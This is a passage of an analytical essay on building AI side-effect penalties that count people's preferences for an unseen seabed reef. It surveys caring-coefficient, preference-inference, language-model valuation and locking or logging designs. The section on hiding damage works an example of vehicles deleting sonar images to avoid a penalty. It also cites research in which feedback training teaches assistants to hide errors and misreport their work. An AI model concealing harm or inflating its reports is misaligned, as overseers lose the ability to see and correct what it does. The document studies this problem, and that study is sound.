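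The federal rule has changed very little over the same period. The version in force on July 16, 2026 still defines injury as a measurable change and value as what people would pay or accept. Its definitions and instructions for calculating how much restoration is needed were last amended in 2002. Where trustees can provide resources of the same type, quality and comparable value, they must still consider replacing what the public lost before putting a price on it.

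## Building existence preferences into an AI side-effect measure

Officials assess an oil spill afterwards, when they can send down a camera to see the damage. A side-effect measure has to influence the vehicles' choice of route beforehand, so it must already have a figure or a rule for the reef and for everything else the vehicles might crush.

### Other people's value functions

Reachability and attainable utility look at what the system itself can still do. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead score the state a system leaves behind by what it is worth to others, which is a better starting point for counting existence preferences. While it works, the system earns α₁ times its ordinary reward. At the last step it also earns something on other people's behalf:

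last reward = α₁ × task reward + γ × α₂ × Σ over V of P(V) × V(s′)

Here s′ is the state in which the system finishes. Each V is a value function, which gives the total reward that some other person or agent can expect from that state onwards. P(V) is the probability of V. The value functions can cover many people or several guesses about one person. The factor γ discounts later rewards.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. The system ignores its own task if α₁ is 0 and everyone else if α₂ is 0. A longer version of the formula gives each person a separate coefficient.

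They tested the idea in a grid world where two agents each have to build a box in a factory that has only one key. When both agents worked at the same time, the results depended on the weight the first agent gave to the second:

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
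| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so it will return the key even if it gives the second agent a very small weight. A large weight can lead an agent to harm others. In another example, a neighbour loses 20 points whenever someone walks through their garden. An agent that gives the neighbour a weight of 1 walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, and a third agent then has to take a longer path. A system that gave the reef's admirers a very large weight might keep the fishers away from the reef.

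One version of the formula penalises only losses. It replaces V(s′) with

min(V(s′), V(s₀))

where s₀ is the state at the start, so that making someone better off earns nothing extra. In one test, several agents want to play with a doll. The ordinary formula moves the doll closer to most of them, while the loss-only version leaves it alone because moving it would hurt one agent.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that a system could still do harm and then just enough good to balance it. In the reef case, a gain to the fishers can cancel the admirers' loss if the designer uses one value function for both groups, but not if each person has a separate one.

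Whether the formula counts the reef's destruction for admirers who never learn of it depends on what goes into V, as it does with the utility function in Richens and colleagues' definition of harm. The formula allows V to depend on whether the reef is intact, in which case crushing the reef lowers V, or only on what an admirer believes, in which case V stays the same. The garden example describes the neighbour as very upset, but the neighbour loses the points when someone walks through, and the example doesn't require the neighbour to find out.

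A system can also consider other people by imagining itself in their place. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid world based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, who smashed a vat to save a child who had fallen in. Its agent has an empathy reward for helping people and a separate penalty for side effects. In the simplest map, with nobody trapped, agents with only the empathy reward left less than 1 percent of the vats standing, because the vats were in the way. Adding the penalty raised this to 99 percent. Breaking the reef, like breaking an empty vat, makes no one's situation worse, and imagining oneself in the place of a person far away wouldn't reveal that they care about the reef.

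Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't work out how a system would obtain realistic value functions. They mention watching the environment, running simulations and crowdsourcing, but each is hard to apply to a reef that nobody sees.

### An incentive to hide the damage

If a measure counts only the distress people feel, a system can lower its penalty by keeping them from finding out about the harm. Suppose the vehicles would lose 10 points of task reward by driving around the reef. A shortcut would crush it, with a 20 percent chance that people find out and feel 100 points of distress. The expected penalty for the shortcut is 20 points, so the vehicles go around. But if they can give up 1 point to delete their sonar images and cut that chance to 2 percent, the shortcut's expected loss is only 3 points, so they crush the reef and delete the images. If the penalty depended on the reef's condition,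 deleting the images would not lower it.

A designer who thinks unseen losses do count can create the same incentive by accident. Developers train many AI models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a model's behaviour and the model learns to produce what they prefer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when these people see only part of what the model did. The training then rewards

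G_obs(s) = Σ over s* of B(s* | o) × G(s*)

In this formula, s is what really happened and o is the part of it that people saw. B is the probability they assign to each possible course of events s*, given what they saw, and G is how good that course of events really is. G_obs therefore measures how good events look to them.

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI assistant installs software and people judge it by a log. The assistant can hide error messages. If people who see no error are insufficiently suspicious, training teaches the assistant to hide failures. Lang and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where the same events always produce the same observations. If training on partial observations leads to suboptimal behaviour, then compared with optimal behaviour, the model makes people overestimate it more, gives up real value to avoid being underestimated, or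 both. For example, an assistant might give up value by filling the log with details that the user would rather not see, so that people don't underestimate its work.

It might seem enough to tell the learning program what people can and cannot see. In four small tests, this led to the best behaviour three times, once by luck. The remaining difficulty is that some preferences never affect people's judgements. Suppose the raters of the seabed vehicles see only the message "equipment delivered" and always think there is a 10 percent chance that coral was crushed. Their ratings then reveal only this average:

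0.9 × value if intact + 0.1 × value if crushed

An average rating of 0.9 fits raters who give an intact reef 1 and a crushed one 0. It also fits raters who don't care and give both 0.9, and raters who want the reef gone and give an intact one 0.5 and a crushed one 4.5. Collecting more ratings of the same message won't distinguish these three groups.

In Lang and colleagues' analysis, hiding the damage is a mistake in training, because people care about what happened, but it is the correct solution under a measure that counts only distress. A designer who accepts the experience requirement therefore needs a separate reason to forbid concealment, such as a rule that the system must report honestly.

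Later work has found the training problem in practice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given straight after a conversation, and another on ratings given after the evaluator had seen a simulated outcome, then tested both with 200 people. The first chatbot's score fell from 3.74 out of 5 to 2.65 once buyers learned whether the product met their needs, and its regret rate was 64 percent. The second chatbot's score went from 3.69 to 3.71, with a regret rate of 23 percent. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same diagnosis to software agents that people judge on final results without checking the effects on the agents' environment.

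Showing evaluators the outcome would help the reef only if they were shown the seabed. A customer with the wrong television eventually finds out, but nobody would find out about harm to the reef unless the developer decided to look. Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap evaluations based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on full information. For the vehicles, that could mean sending a camera down after a random sample of trips.

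### Preferences that behaviour doesn't reveal

A system could also try to learn what people value from what they do. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a vase is still standing in the middle of a busy room, the people who live there have probably been careful with it. Their program considers the preferences a person called Alice might have, and looks for those that make the present state of the room most likely:

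P(room now | preferences) = Σ over pasts of P(past that ends in this room | preferences)

Suppose Alice has walked past the vase ten times, and someone who didn't care about it would knock it over on one pass in ten. The vase would almost certainly survive if Alice cared, but would have only a 0.9¹⁰ chance, or about 35 percent, if she didn't. Finding it intact therefore nearly triples the odds that she cares.

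The program did well in most of Shah and colleagues' tests. It avoided breaking a vase and a toy train, and it inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked. It also put a battery in the train when the train needed one. Two general penalties on change prevented the robot from doing this when its stated task left out the train. But the program failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. Even an Alice who didn't care about vases would have left that one standing, so the program gave it almost no weight and the robot broke it, while both general penalties protected it.

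The reef is an extreme case of the vase that Alice never went near. Nobody could have crushed it, so it would be intact whether or not people cared about it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can infer from a spotless carpet that people have avoided stepping on it. That inference works because people could have stepped on the carpet. Nobody has been to the reef, which is far below the surface, so a robot can't infer from its condition that people value it more than the pebble beside it, which is just as untouched.

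When the program wasn't given Alice's starting position, it did spare the distant vase, because some of her possible routes would have passed it. This doesn't help much with the reef, since ordinary people are very unlikely to have been to the deep seabed. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to more complex simulated robots, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the method still relies on human actions having shaped what the robot finds.

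Economists have the same difficulty with existence value, as in Larson's formula. Shah and colleagues' program looks for physical traces of behaviour rather than purchases, but a preference that changes no action produces neither. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. The program would not infer that people want oxygen in the air, because people didn't put it there. They think this matters little for household robots and could matter more for more capable systems.

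Some existence preferences leave evidence. If a government has closed the ridge to trawlers, or thousands of people have donated to protect it, a system could learn from that. But relying on such evidence would favour reefs that already have organised supporters over those that few people have heard of.

### Asking people, or asking a language model

The remaining option is to ask people what the reef is worth to them. The Deepwater Horizon survey took years to value the damage from one spill. A designer who needs values for thousands of things might ask a language model instead.

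In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) tested six models on a published survey about water quality in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. Each model advised an imaginary household on whether to vote for a cleaner-water policy that would cost it $20 to $3,000 a year in taxes for five years.

The older models did badly. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times in the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year, and GPT-4o mini voted yes 87 percent of the time at that price. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every consistency test that Alexander and Kling could score. Their support fell as the tax rose, and they never valued a policy below a less ambitious one it included. But their valuations averaged about four and six times the human ones.

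The results for a watershed away from the household's home are the most relevant to existence value, although some people might visit it. The table gives the yearly tax each would accept, with income set at $75,000 for the models. Level 1 is the natural state and Level 6 is extreme degradation.

| Improvement away from home | People | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every area improves by one level | $165 | $462 | $925 |
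| No area is worse than Level 2 | $225 | $651 | $801 |
| No area is worse than Level 3 | $95 | $485 | $541 |

The comparison is approximate, partly because the people were voting for themselves and the models were giving advice. The models' valuations also hardly changed when the policy covered a much larger area. Sonnet 5 valued the Level 2 policy at $1,808 for the home watershed and $1,753 for a region about 25 times as large that contained it. People valued it at $492 and $463. Both differences are small enough to be noise, but a penalty based on these values would hardly rise with the area damaged.

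In *Does artificial intelligence care about nature more than we do?*, Jaung gave environmental choice experiments from 21 countries to three open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The models valued nature more than people did, and their non-use values were especially high. The gap was largest in Western countries. Jaung warns that strict protection based on such values could hurt small-scale fishers and others who live off the protected places.

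With consumer goods, a model's estimates can be too low instead. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5's values for more laptop storage and memory were 64 to 90 percent of what people would pay. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports earlier research in which training models on people's choices about the same type of product improved their estimates of willingness to pay. Without such training, the estimates were often inaccurate or even had the wrong sign. For the reef, this training would require surveying people about similar reefs, which the designer was trying to avoid.

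The most favourable result concerns preferences about people's own lives. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories that differed in features such as income, longevity and working conditions. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This is good evidence that a model can reproduce common preferences, but it may not extend to preferences about a particular ridge on the seabed, because people write far less about any such ridge than about pay and health.

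*Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) found that when AI models predicted how much people would accept to give something up, their accuracy varied across goods and demographic groups. A designer therefore can't measure the error for rivers and apply the same correction to reefs. Neither a model nor a survey determines whose preferences should be counted.

### The reef in numbers

An invented example shows how much these errors matter. Suppose 100 fishers would each lose $500 if the vehicles crushed the reef, or $50,000 in all. Two million people from different households would each pay $3 to save it, or $6 million in all. The non-use value is 120 times the use value. Going around the reef would cost the company $200,000.

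| Whose loss counts | Penalty for the shortcut | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|
| The fishers | $50,000 | Shortcut |
| The fishers and the 1 percent of admirers who will hear | $110,000 | Shortcut |
| The fishers and all two million admirers | $6.05 million | Detour |

If everyone counts, the penalty doesn't need to be accurate. The detour is worthwhile as long as the admirers' loss exceeds $150,000, or 7.5 cents each. The survey figure could be almost 40 times too high and the detour would still be worthwhile, so neither the usual gap between stated and real payments nor a language model's sixfold error would change the route. Similarly, the detour would be worthwhile with any caring coefficient for the admirers above 1/40 of the coefficient for the fishers and the company.

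The result changes when there are many reefs. Suppose the company faces the same choice at 1,000 of them, each with its own 100 fishers, and the same two million people care about them all. A measure that scores each incident separately charges $3 a household every time, or $3,000 for each household and $6 billion in total. Suppose each household would really pay only $60 to save all 1,000 reefs:

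| 1,000 reefs | Scored separately | Scored together |
|---|---|---|
| Fishers' losses | $50 million | $50 million |
| Admirers' losses | $6 billion | $120 million |
| Cost of all the detours | $200 million | $200 million |
| Cheaper choice | Detours | Shortcuts |

The $3,000 and $60 figures are invented, and the gap between them is far larger than the one in the survey of rivers and lakes, where the parts added up to about three times the whole. But an AI system can encounter many more separate cases than any survey has asked about, so a similar error could grow much larger.

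Someone could object that the $60 limit reflects what households can afford. If people have a right to the reefs, the correct measure is their willingness to accept compensation for losing them, which could be $3,000 a household or more. The designer would still have to value the reefs together, because that amount also depends on which reefs people have already lost.

One way to do this is to keep a running count:

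penalty for the nth reef = W(n) − W(n − 1)

W(n) is the value people put on avoiding the loss of n reefs. The count has to include losses caused by every company and every system, or each one's losses will be valued as if they started from the first reef. The designer also needs to know how W grows with n. Suppose households would pay $10 of their $60 to save the first 900 reefs and $50 to save the last 100. Each early reef is then worth about 1 cent per household, and the vehicles should crush it. They should go around the last 100, which are worth 50 cents each per household, or $1 million each across all households. Surveys would have to detect that pattern, but the evidence on scope shows that people's answers often barely change with the size of the loss.

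### Four designs

A designer doesn't have to use stated values. The rules for assessing oil-spill damage suggest other approaches, but lawmakers and officials wrote those rules for human trustees and companies, so applying them to an AI system is an inference.

Counting stated values is the only one of the four designs that directly measures how much people care. It can weigh the reef against the cost of the detour, and it ignores the pebble. But the stated values are uncertain, and the values for separate harms may not sum to the value people would put on all of them together.

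A system can protect particular things without putting a price on them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* describes a method in which the system first treats every feature it is unsure about as locked. It looks for a plan that changes none of these features, and asks a person for permission only if no such plan exists. In a later version, the system stops work if it cannot avoid the damage. The vehicles would go around a locked reef whether or not anyone would hear of its loss, and the method computes no total that could be inflated.

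Locking irreplaceable things seems sensible because habitat equivalency fails for them. But somebody has to choose what to put on the list, and famous places will probably be added first. A list also doesn't protect ordinary reefs, even if a thousand of them disappear. And if every route crosses something locked, the system asks its user for permission, but the user here is the company, which saves money by granting it.

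Logging every physical change separates recording damage from valuing it, as the trustees did with the corals near the Deepwater Horizon well. People who had never heard of the reef could read the log and decide whether they minded the damage. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* also presents a public repository of incidents from scientific reports and news articles, and anyone can submit a case. But damage to the seabed would need to be recorded automatically, since no one is there to report it.

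The Gulf corals declined slowly, which suggests that one photograph after each trip would not be enough. The log would also need to be outside the system's control, because agents often report success when they have failed. Its main weakness is that it would reveal damage too late to protect a reef that takes centuries to grow, unless the prospect of a later penalty changes what the system does. The log is also a poor match for a measure that counts only distress, because publishing it would cause the distress being measured.

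Requiring repair in kind has advantages over using survey values. It gives the system a cost it can consider in advance. If the shortcut would crush 2 hectares of coral, and replacing them would cost $150,000 a hectare, the penalty is $300,000, so the vehicles take the $200,000 detour. Twice the damage costs twice as much to repair, and 1,000 such incidents cost $300 million however the designer groups them.

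The cost of repair doesn't measure how much people care about what was damaged. Restoring a patch of gravel that nobody minds losing could be very expensive, and a reef that people love might be cheap to replace with something they don't want. Very old corals may have no replacement at all. As with habitat equivalency analysis, the result also depends on the unit used.

| Design | How a system could escape the penalty | What the sources support | What is inferred |
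|---|---|---|---|
| Count stated values | Hide the damage, if the values depend on beliefs | How surveys produce values, and where they fail | Using those values as a penalty |
| Protect listed things | Use a map that leaves the reef out | Locking features until a person gives permission | Listing whatever has no replacement |
| Log every change | Leave the damage out of its own log | Recording injury without pricing it | Automatic logs and repeat visits |
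| Require repair in kind | Avoid inspection, or choose an easy unit | Replacing lost habitat after a spill | Charging a system for repair in advance |

The designs work at different times, so a company could combine them. Before the first trip, it could survey the ridge with a camera, both to record the baseline and to let people outside the company propose what to lock. Stated values would help decide which reefs to lock, a choice that needs only a rough ranking. For everything else, the company could charge the vehicles the expected cost of repair and have an independent inspector check a sample of the routes.
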